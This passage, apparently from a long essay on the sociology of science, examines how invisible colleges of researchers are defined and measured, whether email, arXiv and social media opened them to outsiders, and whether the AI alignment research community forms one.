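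No one has run all these comparisons on a single area. The table gives what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one:

| Explanation | Who leaves or stays away first | Papers per new author | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems run out | Experienced people with good options elsewhere | Fall | More effort per result, even with steady funding |
| Framework fails | People who join a new framework | Unclear | Reports of failures increase before the decline |
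| No successors | Students | Rise | Average age of authors climbs |
| Support ends | Whoever depended on the funder | Little change until the cut | Work continues where other funders pay |
| Rival takes recruits | Students | Rise | The rival gains new authors at the same time |
| Canon becomes fixed | Nobody | Little change | The most-cited list stops changing while output grows |
| Leaders deter newcomers | Outsiders | Rise | Outsiders arrive after a leader dies or retires |
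| Success | Senior people who have finished the job | Unclear | Other fields use the results more |

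## Disputes over what counts as an invisible college

Sociologists can't say whether a core recruited newcomers or kept them out without knowing who belonged to it, and they never agreed on how to decide that. Chubin lists fifteen names they had given to groups of scientists, including "cluster", "coherent group", "theory group" and "school of thought". He thought that perhaps only "invisible college" had caught on, but the people who use that term don't all mean the same thing by it.

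### One area, several colleges

Price gave two different sizes for an invisible college. In 1963 he put it at about 100 members. In 1971, *Some remarks on elitism in information and the invisible college phenomenon* described an elite of about the square root of the number of people in the field. The two figures agree only in a field of 10,000 people, far more than the 300 to 500 at which he expected a subfield to break up.

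Crane defined the college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area", as quoted by Harvey. Applied to the 221 rural sociologists she studied, different definitions give colleges of very different sizes. Price's square-root rule gives a college of 15. Crane's network of productive scientists has 8 people, or 19 with the medium producers. A group the size of one of Price's citation clusters, about 100 authors, would include nearly half the area. Kadushin's social circle has no fixed size because it has no boundary. The rural sociologists named outsiders about as often as one another, so their circle could extend well into the rest of sociology.

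In their 1975 article "Problem Areas and Research Networks in Science", Michael Mulkay, Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar described research networks as concentrations of ties that keep shifting, because scientists belong to several networks at once and move between them. Crane cited the article in 1989 when she said that later studies had mostly supported her book. It does support her view that networks form and dissolve as an area develops, but its account makes it hard to list a network's members.

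The size of the college matters to the theory. It would be striking if most newcomers had a teacher or friend among only 15 members, but if the college has 100 members in an area of 221 people, most newcomers would know one of them anyway.

### Formal records, informal talk

Price's theory was about conversations, visits and unpublished drafts. Leah Lievrouw, a communication scholar, argued in "Reconciling Structure and Process in the Study of Scholarly Communication" (1990) that the people who tested it had mostly measured documents and formal ties, such as citations, co-authorships and student-supervisor relationships, and then described what they found as informal communication. Price had done this in 1965, when he equated clusters in a citation network with invisible colleges. Much of Crane's questionnaire is open to the same objection.

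Lievrouw proposed defining an invisible college as a set of informal communication relations among researchers who share a specific interest or goal. Its members need not be eminent, productive or numerous. This definition fixes the mismatch between idea and evidence, but it would count three doctoral students who swap drafts as a college, and a historian who has only the published papers could never establish that a college existed.

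Asking scientists about their contacts also has problems, which Collins (1974) had already set out in *The TEA Set*. Scientists report only the kinds of tie they are asked about. Susan Crawford's study of sleep researchers, for example, counted two people as linked if they had been in contact at least three times in the past year, and put anyone with six such links in the core. Collins saw no reason for choosing three contacts over two or four, and a single extra link can join two cliques into one. A six-month stay in a colleague's laboratory might also count as one contact.

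Scientists may also forget the contacts that matter most. Collins drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that the only link between two groups is usually weak. If Ann is close to both Ben and Carl, Ben and Carl will probably meet, so a close friendship between members of two groups soon leads to others. An idea from outside an area is therefore likely to arrive through a passing acquaintance, whom scientists are unlikely to name on a questionnaire.

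Crane knew that her measures were approximate, but argued that several together gave a fairly complete picture. Collins replied that Crane never showed the separate networks, so readers could not see whether they matched. Crane's theory allows for weak ties, since leaders in it bring in ideas from elsewhere, but her method was poorly suited to finding such ties.

### Who draws the boundary?

It is hard to decide which papers belong to an area, and the choice affects both the list of members and the growth curve. Woolgar argued in 1976 that researchers define scientific groups more than they identify them, because they first choose a subject and a literature and then find the group that wrote it.

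Chubin and Studer's *Knowledge and structures of scientific growth measurement of a cancer problem domain* (1979) shows the size of the effect. They studied reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which Howard Temin and David Baltimore had discovered in 1970. They found 656 articles from the next few years in three indexes. About 80 per cent were in *Index Medicus*, and only 22 per cent of those were also in at least one of the other two. A search of *Index Medicus* alone would therefore have found about 525 articles, and a search of only the other two about 250.

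Chubin and Studer's co-authorship maps prominently featured the large laboratories of the US National Cancer Institute, which also funded much of the research in the hope of finding a viral cause of cancer. Temin and Baltimore worked elsewhere. A core in the literature may therefore reflect where a funder spent its money, and Chubin and Studer concluded that such maps need to be read alongside a history of the science and its politics.

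Analysts can check whether a boundary is arbitrary by drawing it in several ways and seeing whether the same people turn up. To find every British laboratory that was building a new type of gas laser, Collins asked each laboratory to name others and reached seven. He then tried three other methods. A questionnaire to every physics department found three of the seven, a check of grant applications found four, and a search for papers that cited the original articles found one. None found a new laboratory, so the list of seven looks sound. The citation search, which found the fewest, was the method closest to those that Lievrouw criticized.

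### What the members believe

Crane suggested that a small group of scientists might settle on a paradigm and pass it on to everyone else. Her surveys recorded who influenced whom but not what they came to believe, and two scientists who exchange every draft may still disagree about what the results mean. For sociologists such as Barry Barnes and David Bloor at Edinburgh, the surveys left out the main question of why scientists accept a claim. They wanted to explain acceptance in the same way whether or not the claim later proved right.

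Collins thought that the people in a social circle need not be the people who share a paradigm, because much of what scientists learn is tacit knowledge that nobody can fully write down. A pupil may remember being taught to move a term across an equation, but nobody remembers learning that *x* means the same in chalk as in print. If scientists absorb part of a paradigm in this way, they cannot report on a questionnaire where they learned it.

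Collins's example was the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Much was written about it, but Collins met nobody who had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had worked in one. Even they did not know which details mattered. One British laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes to the exact curve that the equations specified, while another got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with aluminium banister rail.

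These findings count against Crane's method but support Price's basic idea, because they show that scientists learned things through personal contact that they could not learn from papers. However, they come from a study of a new experimental technique, and Collins acknowledged that he had probably picked an unusually good case. His claim that theoretical work is similar rests on philosophical argument.

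Harvey's complaint that the theory treats rapid growth as proof of a college doesn't apply to Lievrouw's definition, which leaves growth out. The laser offers limited support for Crane's claim that research areas with few personal ties grow linearly. Its builders co-operated badly, and papers citing the original article appeared at a steady rate of about thirteen a quarter, though this is only one count over a few years.

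### Zuccala's repair

Alesia Zuccala tried to settle the matter in "Modeling the Invisible College" (2006). She agreed with Lievrouw that researchers had confused records with communication, but thought a definition needed both. She defined an invisible college as a set of researchers who may work far apart but who interact, share interests in a subject, often publish on it, and communicate formally and informally to reach important goals in it.

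Zuccala's main contribution was to separate the subject from the people who interact within it and from the setting in which they find and use information. A citation map can outline the subject, and interviews or observation can then show who talks to whom. Chubin and Studer had made a similar move when they treated their "problem domain" as purely intellectual and assumed nothing about its social structure. With this separation, a research area can have one college, several or none. But Zuccala did not say how much interaction is enough or which goals are important.

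Her definition did not end the confusion. Aurora Teixeira's "Mapping the (in)visible college(s) in the field of entrepreneurship" (2011) relied heavily on journal citations, and Caroline Wagner's *The New Invisible College* (2008) extended the term to international collaboration across science. David (2012) uses "invisible colleges" in the subtitle of *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* to refer to the networks in its title. By contrast, *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, a handbook chapter by Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), lists invisible colleges separately from specialties and research areas.

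### Hard cases

Secret research on cryptography shows why it is useful to separate research areas from invisible colleges. Between 1970 and 1974, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of the British signals agency GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in America in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon found a practical system. The British work stayed secret until 1997. An analyst who had all the papers today would put both groups in one research area and might count all eight people as its core, but no invisible college connected the two groups. The British results did circulate informally, but only among colleagues at one institution.

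The British laser builders were only partly secretive. Most would let visitors look round, but some answered questions without volunteering anything, and one told Collins that he gave the truth, "but not the whole truth". In eight of the 21 possible pairs among the seven laboratories, the two laboratories did not know of each other's interest in the laser, and they made no contact even after Collins told them. Nearly all the help came from North America or from one well-equipped government laboratory, which had little to fear from competitors. Lievrouw's definition might count the builders as an invisible college, since their contacts were informal and they shared a goal, but it would be an odd one because most of them avoided each other.

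Definitions also differ on whether to include schools that form around one teacher. The followers of B. F. Skinner worked at many universities and kept in close touch, so they meet Lievrouw's definition of an invisible college and probably Zuccala's. Crane excluded them because they resisted outside ideas. But if a group must be open to count as a college, and openness keeps an area productive, then Crane's claim that colleges help knowledge to grow is partly true by definition. Her distinction between colleges and schools is also hard to apply. Price and Beaver's biochemists, the first invisible college that anyone measured, had two rival leaders and may have been two schools.

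The members of a funded consortium are easy to find. The ATLAS experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN has about 3,000 scientific authors, who normally sign its papers together. One such paper creates about 4.5 million pairs of co-authors, most of whom have never spoken to each other. Members see results long before publication, but under written rules, with elected leaders and internal review. By Lievrouw's definition, ATLAS is not a college, though it surely contains some, and the author lists don't help identify them.

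### Criteria that someone can check

The definitions yield six criteria:

| Criterion | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Results travel informally before publication | Price (1963), Lievrouw | Letters, drafts or talks that reached members before the paper did |
| Members work at different institutions | Price (1963), Zuccala | Affiliations of the people in contact |
| The core is in mutual contact | Price (1963), Crane | Both people in most pairs confirm that they discuss research |
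| The core writes a large share of the papers | Price (1971), Crane | Papers per author, over a stated period |
| The core confers standing | Price (1963) | Invitations and recommendations that come before jobs or grants |
| Newcomers enter through the core | Crane | Supervisors, first co-authors and whoever introduced the newcomer |

The first three features are the best ones for deciding whether a group is an invisible college. The other three are claims about what a college does, and they can be tested only if the definition leaves them out. By this definition, a group of friends at five universities who exchange drafts but write little and recruit nobody is still an invisible college, though one without much influence.

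Analysts have tended to start with the share of papers because papers are the easiest thing to count, but by that test alone Lotka's physicists would count as an invisible college.

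## Whether email, preprint servers and forums opened the colleges up

Price's invisible colleges depended on mail and air travel, and researchers without contacts in them learned of new work when the journal arrived. Computer networks made it almost free to send a draft or a question anywhere. This change leads to two opposite predictions about how the networks would affect a college.

One possibility is that outsiders gain most from email, preprint servers and forums. These give someone at a remote teaching college good colleagues and early news for the first time, but add little for a professor in a leading department who already has both.

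In *Electronic Communities*, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) described how easier communication over distance could instead narrow the range of people scientists talk to. Like Price, they began with the fact that a scientist has time for only so many contacts. A chemist limited by distance talks to the physicist down the corridor, but once distance stops mattering, the chemist can spend the same hours talking to chemists elsewhere. In one of their examples, twelve people each know one of three subjects. If they talk only to neighbours, the average similarity of what any two of them come to know is 0.77, where 1 means identical knowledge. If they can reach everyone and prefer their own subject, it falls to 0.27, and the three communities no longer share any members.

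A preference for quality can divide people in the same way. If good researchers prefer to talk to other good researchers, the best ones fill their time with each other, and the top group is closed even though nobody in it wants to exclude outsiders. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did not think this had to happen, since people who like variety would use a network to find more of it.

Both predictions can be right if they concern different things. Networks could give everyone access to new papers at the same time. Access to conversation is harder to share because it takes up the other person's time. Standing, meaning the attention and credit a researcher's work receives, is partly a matter of rank, so one person's gain can be another's loss.

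### Oceanographers and engineers on email

Oceanographers took to email early because their colleagues might be in another country or on a ship. *Returns to Science* (Hesse, Sproull and colleagues, 1993) surveyed a sample of users of SCIENCEnet, a commercial network with about 4,000 subscribers, and received 257 replies, a 76 per cent response rate. Among scientists with doctorates, those who used the network more had published more papers, won more recognition and knew more oceanographers, even after allowing for seniority and the prestige of their institutions. This analysis left out the 32 heaviest users, who knew 145 oceanographers on average, compared with 46 for light users, but had published the fewest papers. They spent 43 per cent of their time on planning and administration.

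The evidence that outsiders gained more is thin. Network use was more strongly associated with publishing papers among scientists who worked inland, far from the research ships, and more strongly associated with recognition among younger scientists. Both results narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07), and they were the strongest of nine tests. If there were no real differences between the groups, nine independent tests would still produce at least two results that strong about one time in eight. The survey also covered only existing subscribers. Hesse and colleagues said they could not show that the network caused anything, and productive scientists may have more reason to write to people.

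Bitnet, an early academic network, allows a better test because universities joined it at different times, with three connected in 1981 and 225 by 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) counted papers written jointly by 270 American universities in seven electrical engineering journals. It compared the change in collaboration between pairs of universities that both joined with the change over the same years in pairs where at least one had not. Joining raised the rate of collaboration by about 40 per cent.

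Agrawal and Goldfarb then divided the universities into thirds by federal research funding. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133 per cent, and the middle universities published more. They detected no gain for the bottom third. The effect on collaboration was several times larger when the top and middle universities were close together, like MIT and Northeastern in Boston. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many co-authors had once worked at the same institution, most often as teacher and student. Email seems to have helped people who could already meet, or already had, rather than opening colleges to strangers.

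This design comes fairly close to showing that joining caused the rise in collaboration, because collaboration did not rise before a pair of universities joined or when only one of them did. Agrawal and Goldfarb could not completely rule out that a university joined just as its engineers were becoming more ambitious. The seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so the study shows a change in who took part but can't show that engineers produced more research.

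Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, used the same staggered dates to study patents. Inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after Bitnet arrived, mostly in new teams, while company inventors without university ties did not. This difference makes a local boom a less likely explanation and suggests that the benefits went mainly to people with a link to the network.

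### Closer together and further apart

More collaboration over long distances does not refute Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, whose prediction is about whom people choose. Rosenblat and Mobius (2004), in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?*, tested it on economists. In their model, everyone works on four projects at a time. Two are with nearby people in the same subject. Each of the other two can be with a neighbour in a different subject, or with someone far away in the same subject, if the project is worth the cost of communicating. If the chance that it is worth the cost is α, the share of all communication that stays within a subject is

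(1 + α)/2

Easier communication raises α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But messages also travel further, so in a large community news takes less time to reach a randomly chosen person. Both predictions therefore come true, because subjects drift apart even as individuals get closer.

Rosenblat and Mobius studied co-authored papers in top economics journals from 1969 to 1999. In the 1990s, economists were 30 per cent more likely than in the 1980s to take up a possible project with a distant American colleague, and 20 per cent less likely to take up one with a colleague unlike themselves. Both changes fit the model well. But the comparison covers only two decades, and economics may have become more specialized for reasons unrelated to the internet.

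### A famous address

If early news and good conversation are available only in a few places, moving to one of them should make a researcher more productive. In *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) followed everyone they could find who had worked in economics or finance at one of 25 leading North American universities. Many of these people moved, so the researchers could compare the same person in different departments. In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five department from outside the top five could expect to publish 60 per cent more pages, adjusted for journal quality. By the 1990s this gain had almost disappeared.

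The gap in average output between the top 25 universities and the rest still grew, because the most productive researchers continued to gather at prestigious universities even though they no longer needed to be there to do their work. Among papers by authors at the top 25, the share with a co-author at a less prestigious university rose from about 32 per cent in the early 1970s to 61 per cent in 2004.

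Kim and colleagues credit cheaper communication for the shrinking advantage of being at a leading university, after finding that several other explanations did not fit. The inference is reasonable, but they did not observe anyone's communication, and the advantage was already shrinking in the 1980s, before the web. Their sample is also a poor guide to outsiders, because everyone in it had been at a leading university at some point. A professor who left Chicago for somewhere smaller could keep in touch with old colleagues, but an outsider had none there to write to.

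### The list that replaced the A-list

Particle physicists were mailing each other preprints long before the web. From 1968, librarians at SLAC, a laboratory in California, also produced a weekly list of new preprints, which went to over a thousand subscribers, according to *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing*. But the list gave only titles. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, recalls that authors mailed photocopies of their papers to a small "A-list", that people lower down depended on those above them for copies, and that young researchers at less prestigious universities often received none.

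Joanne Cohn, a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began collecting preprints in one subject by email and forwarding them to more than a hundred people, most of them young. Feynman diagrams had spread from the same institute. In June 1991 a physicist complained to Paul Ginsparg that emailed papers were filling his disk quota while he travelled. Ginsparg wrote a program that stored the papers in one place and sent them only on request. It received its first paper on 14 August, and some of its first users came from Cohn's list. Ginsparg expected about 100 papers a year and planned to delete each after three months, but the server, now called arXiv, received 400 in its first six months and kept them all.

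Anyone with a network connection could now see a paper on the same day as the A-list. Ginsparg, the founder, reports that physicists in poorer countries told him they finally felt in the loop. The people who wrote to thank him are not a random sample, but a free public list plainly reaches people whom a private mailing did not.

Researchers who can see a paper on arXiv may not read it. arXiv announces each day's new papers in the order they arrived. Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list received about twice as many citations as those further down. Some authors aim for the top by submitting just after the daily deadline, and they may do so with their best work, so Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated out papers that seemed to have reached the top by accident. The median number of citations was 83 per cent higher for all astrophysics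 papers in first place, and 44 per cent higher for the accidental ones.

The accidental papers are close to a natural experiment, though sorting them from the deliberate ones takes some guesswork. They show how much a few hours of visibility can matter years later, as cumulative advantage would predict. They also show that attention remains scarce even with a public list, which only changes who receives it, here partly through lucky timing.

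### Someone to vouch for you

For years, most first-time authors could post on arXiv if they had an email address at a university or similar institution. arXiv tightened this rule for mathematics on 10 December 2025 and for all other subjects on 21 January 2026, after a surge in poor submissions. Newcomers now need an established author to endorse them personally, unless they have an institutional address and have already written a paper in the same section.

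Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, counted first-time submitters each week in 143 subject categories from July 2024 to April 2026. Their number fell by about 13 per cent relative to total submissions. The loss was concentrated in subjects where authors have few co-authors, such as economics and quantitative biology, where nearly half of the expected newcomers did not submit. There was little change in subjects with dense co-authorship, such as physics. A student in a large laboratory can ask a supervisor or colleague for an endorsement, but someone in a field where people write alone may have to ask a stranger.

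The six-week gap between mathematics and the other subjects makes this a good design for measuring the rule's effect on arXiv, but it does not show that fewer people did research. Wang's comparison with bioRxiv, the biology archive, suggests that many of the missing authors posted elsewhere. Some may also have been people arXiv wanted to keep out, but a count doesn't distinguish careless submitters from serious beginners without connections. Many newcomers now need a personal contact to post on arXiv, which began as a way around such contacts.

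### What searching did to citations

In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported in *Science* that putting journals online had narrowed what researchers cited. In a database of 34 million articles, he found that as more of a journal's back issues came online, authors cited newer work and their citations went to fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that leafing through printed volumes had led researchers to work they were not looking for, while online searches took them straight to the prevailing opinion.

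Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault replied in 2009 with a century of citation data. They found that citations had become less concentrated, with fewer papers going uncited and a growing share of papers accounting for 80 per cent of citations. The Google Scholar team, which had also found researchers citing older work, reported in 2014 that journals outside the ten most cited in their subject received 47 per cent of citations in 2013, up from 27 per cent in 1995.

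These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Evans estimated the effect of online access while trying to hold other things constant, and the others described the overall trend, which also reflects longer reference lists and a larger literature. But if online access did narrow citations, something else more than offset the effect on these measures. Houssard and colleagues found that citations had become more concentrated on a small elite of papers, so the trend depends on the subjects and measure used. None of this shows whether the authors who benefited were outsiders, since a professor at Harvard can publish in an obscure journal.

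AI systems that suggest references could favour famous work more directly. In 2025 Andres Algaba and colleagues asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to supply references for 10,000 papers. It produced 274,951, and those that existed were generally more highly cited than the ones human authors had chosen. The model worked from memory, so a tool that searches a current database might do better or worse. The study did not examine what scientists do with such suggestions. If they accept them, well-known papers will gain further citations without any contact between the people involved.

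### Talking in public

Email lists and online discussion groups could provide something closer to a college's conversation. In a 2004 study of academic discussion groups, the sociologist Uwe Matzat distinguished two benefits members might get, information and new contacts. Most members only read, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson noted that subscribers to a typical newsgroup far outnumbered the people who posted. Those who only read can get information about a research area while remaining unknown to the people in it.

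The survey of oceanographers gives slight evidence of the difference. Scientists who used email for the committee work of their discipline had more papers and more recognition. Those who used the network to browse for new ideas and people knew more oceanographers but had slightly less recognition. Committee work may bring recognition, but it's at least as likely that recognized scientists are asked to sit on committees, while less recognized ones browse.

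Researchers can get round this problem on social media by choosing at random which papers to promote. In a 2020 trial, a network of chest surgeons tweeted about half of 112 articles. A year later the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average, against 0.7 for the others. The publishing analyst Phil Davis reanalysed the trial soon afterwards and found no benefit. Trevor Branch and ten other scientists with large followings on Twitter, now X, ran a longer experiment, published in 2024. They tweeted about 110 papers, each chosen at random from a set of five new papers in the same journal. Downloads of the tweeted papers roughly tripled at first. After three years these papers had about 10 per cent more citations than the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

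So a tweet brings readers but may not bring many citations. A recommendation from the right person can do more for the author. Jingyi Qiu, Yan Chen, Alain Cohn and Alvin Roth ran an experiment with 519 economists seeking their first academic jobs. Their account tweeted about every candidate's paper, and prominent economists reposted a random half with a comment. The reposted papers got more than five times as many views, and their authors received on average one more invitation to visit a department. Because the papers were chosen at random, differences in the candidates' quality cannot explain these results. This is strong evidence that established figures can confer standing, as Price believed his travelling elite could. Outside the experiment, well-known economists choose whom to recommend, and outsiders usually lack their support.

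### Where an idea starts

Computer scientists were among the first to use email, so their field is a good test of whether it matters where an idea begins. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) used career records for 5,032 professors at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award computer science doctorates. They measured a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates as professors elsewhere. Just 18 departments had trained half of the professors.

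Morgan and colleagues also had paper titles for a subset of 2,583 professors, which they used to find when a department first worked on each of five topics, such as quantum computing. They found 241 such cases. In 88 of them (37 per cent), the department took up the topic when it hired a professor who already worked on it. In 81 per cent of those 88 cases, the professor had trained at a more prestigious university than the one that hired them. A high share is unsurprising, because only about 12 per cent of computer science professors work somewhere more prestigious than where they trained. Ideas that spread through hiring will therefore mostly move to less prestigious universities.

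To test whether hiring mattered, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the paper titles among professors and counted again. For four of the topics, departments had acquired the subject through hiring more often than in the shuffled data. The exception was deep learning, where hiring accounted for 35 per cent of cases, against an expected 34 per cent. Deep learning was popular enough that many professors took it up in their existing departments, so very popular ideas may spread without hiring.

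They then simulated ideas spreading along the hiring network, where p is the chance that an idea passes from one department to another that has hired its graduates. An idea from a lower-ranked department needed a larger p to go equally far. By their fitted formula, the reach of an idea depends on

−p / log(1 − d)

where d is 0.1 for departments in the top tenth, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. An idea from the fifth tenth therefore needs a p about 6.6 times as high as an idea from the top tenth. When Morgan and colleagues let ideas also jump at random to departments that hiring links did not reach, as they might through email or the literature, the least prestigious departments did modestly better and the top ones kept their lead.

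The simulation shows what would follow if ideas spread mainly through hiring. It allowed each department only one random jump, which is too little to represent the internet, so the factor of 6.6 should not be taken as a measurement. The record of 241 adoptions is firmer evidence. Well into the age of email and arXiv, more than a third of departments that took up a new topic did so by hiring someone who already knew it.

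Preprints have not removed the advantage of well-known work either. Citations are more unequal among preprints than among journal articles, according to *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025). Journals reject many papers that nobody would have cited, which could explain some of the difference.

### Papers, conversation and standing

Access to papers has evened out the most, at least in subjects where researchers post preprints, although permission to post them has recently become harder to get. Access to conversation has widened for people at mid-ranked universities and for those who already had a link to the core. Differences in standing have narrowed the least. Departments still take up new topics by hiring from more prestigious departments, and a prominent economist's recommendation still helps a candidate be considered.

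The studies differ a great deal in how well they can show that a technology caused any of this:

| Study | What it compares | Support for a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | Heavy and light users of a network | None |
| Rosenblat and Mobius | Economists in the 1980s and 1990s | Weak |
| Kim and colleagues | The same person in different departments | Good for the department, weak for the internet |
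| Agrawal and Goldfarb | Universities that joined Bitnet at different times | Fairly good |
| Haque and Ginsparg | Papers that topped a list by accident | Fairly good |
| Wang | Subjects before and after a rule change | Good for arXiv only |
| Branch and colleagues | Randomly chosen papers | Strong, for citations |
| Qiu and colleagues | Randomly chosen job candidates | Strong, for interviews |
| Morgan and colleagues | Real and shuffled records of topics | Fairly good for hiring, none for the internet |

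The studies with the strongest designs measure how a small intervention, such as a tweet, affects people already in the profession. The evidence about careers is weakest for the arrival of free preprints in 1991, the change that mattered most to Price's outsiders. arXiv began with a small part of particle physics and spread to other subjects later, so it might be possible to compare researchers who got it early with those who got it late, but none of these studies made that comparison.

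## Whether AI alignment research is an invisible college

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. "AI safety" is a wider term that also covers problems such as accidents and misuse, and many studies of the community use it. Alignment researchers have much of their discussion on a public website, so outsiders can follow the sort of exchange that Price's biochemists had by post. They also talk privately, and many people who publish on alignment never use the website.

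### Forums, workshops and offices

LessWrong is a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. He had earlier founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation devoted to alignment. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists that shares LessWrong's database. Every post there also appears on LessWrong, and anyone can read both.

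Posting on the Alignment Forum is much harder than reading it. According to the site's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a guide written in 2021, it had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. A job in alignment research was not enough to qualify, and the site usually offered membership only after several members had become excited about a person's work. Non-members could post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit a post to the Forum and wait a few days for a decision. A board that included people from the main alignment organisations oversaw major decisions.

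Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to an author's "karma". LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate scores, according to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Users with more karma cast stronger votes, so early success brings some influence over what everyone else sees. On comments, readers vote separately on approval and agreement, and only approval counts towards karma. This lets them reward a good argument for a view they reject, though they may not do so. LessWrong had this system first, and the EA Forum then adopted it. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and whose donors fund a lot of alignment research.

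First-time writers on LessWrong may not submit any AI-generated text. In 2026 the site's staff also tightened the rules for established users, and one researcher complained there that several of their widely read posts would now need a label that readers would take as a sign to ignore them.

Alignment researchers also post preprints on arXiv and send papers to machine learning conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety. The newest work often comes out as preprints and blog posts. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave alignment its own track in 2026. According to *An alignment journal coming soon*, a group of researchers is setting up a peer-reviewed journal that will pay its reviewers and publish their names.

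Researchers meet at workshops too. The *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026 followed others in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco, a series that looks a lot like Price's commuting circuit. Between meetings, many work in a few shared buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Beginners often enter the field through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that pairs them with mentors.

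Some communication among alignment researchers is private or only partly public. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, mention instant messages, as well as manuscripts and notes that circulate half-publicly. Alignment researchers at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can also experiment on models that nobody outside can examine.

### Results before publication

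A group counts as an invisible college if its members share results before publishing them, work at different institutions and include a core of people in contact with one another. Alignment researchers do share results early. The Alignment Forum's guide invites researchers to post any thought they would raise with a colleague in the same laboratory, and such posts are close to what Price called pre-preprints. Formal publication is too slow for many of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told the online AI magazine Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

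But a student in Nairobi can read a public post as soon as a professor in Berkeley can, so insiders get a head start only from private drafts and chats. Nobody seems to have measured that head start. It could be a few days, whereas the biochemists' memos gave them months.

Research inside companies raises the opposite problem, because some of it may never be shared outside them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers and blog posts, mostly out of concern for how they would look, and that researchers hesitated over projects they might not be able to publish. An alignment researcher at one company may therefore know less about a rival's unpublished work than Price's biochemists knew about each other's. The cryptographers at GCHQ were in a similar position.

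### Different employers in the same buildings

Alignment researchers formally meet the requirement of working at different institutions. The Alignment Forum drew its members from AI companies, universities, non-profits and funders. But Price thought that invisible colleges existed because the leading people in a subject lived far apart. Many alignment researchers live within a few miles of one another, and Transformer describes a community in which friends, colleagues and partners work in the same offices or at nearby companies.

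Alignment researchers also change employers often. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later joined a US government body that evaluates AI. Several of METR's researchers came from AI companies, and it also hired people from funders. A list of affiliations therefore makes the group seem more scattered than it is. The part of it in Berkeley may be more like one large department whose members have different employers.

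### Who is in contact with whom

Crane asked researchers whom they talked to. No comparable survey of the leading alignment researchers seems to exist, so the evidence on mutual contact consists of anecdotes and studies of co-authors. The anecdotes strongly suggest an invisible college. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

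The co-author studies cover the whole of AI safety and compare it with AI ethics, which concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias against minorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from the two fields. They used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers, and then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these.

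About 83 per cent of the ties were between people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller's figures for the two sides imply that this would be about 50 per cent if authors chose collaborators without regard to field. The fields are divided, but less sharply than this comparison suggests, since 51 per cent of the authors had used keywords from both.

Few researchers connect AI safety and AI ethics through co-authorship. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 1 per cent were still on 53 per cent of the chains, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide between the fields. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each author's number of ties the same, the figure fell to 38 per cent.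 The best-connected authors are therefore more central than their number of ties alone would explain, which is mild evidence for a core.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, partly from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without much discussion, 59 tried to connect the two and 32 attacked the other side. The 95.4 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because a paper on a new way to train chatbots has no particular reason to discuss the ethics literature.

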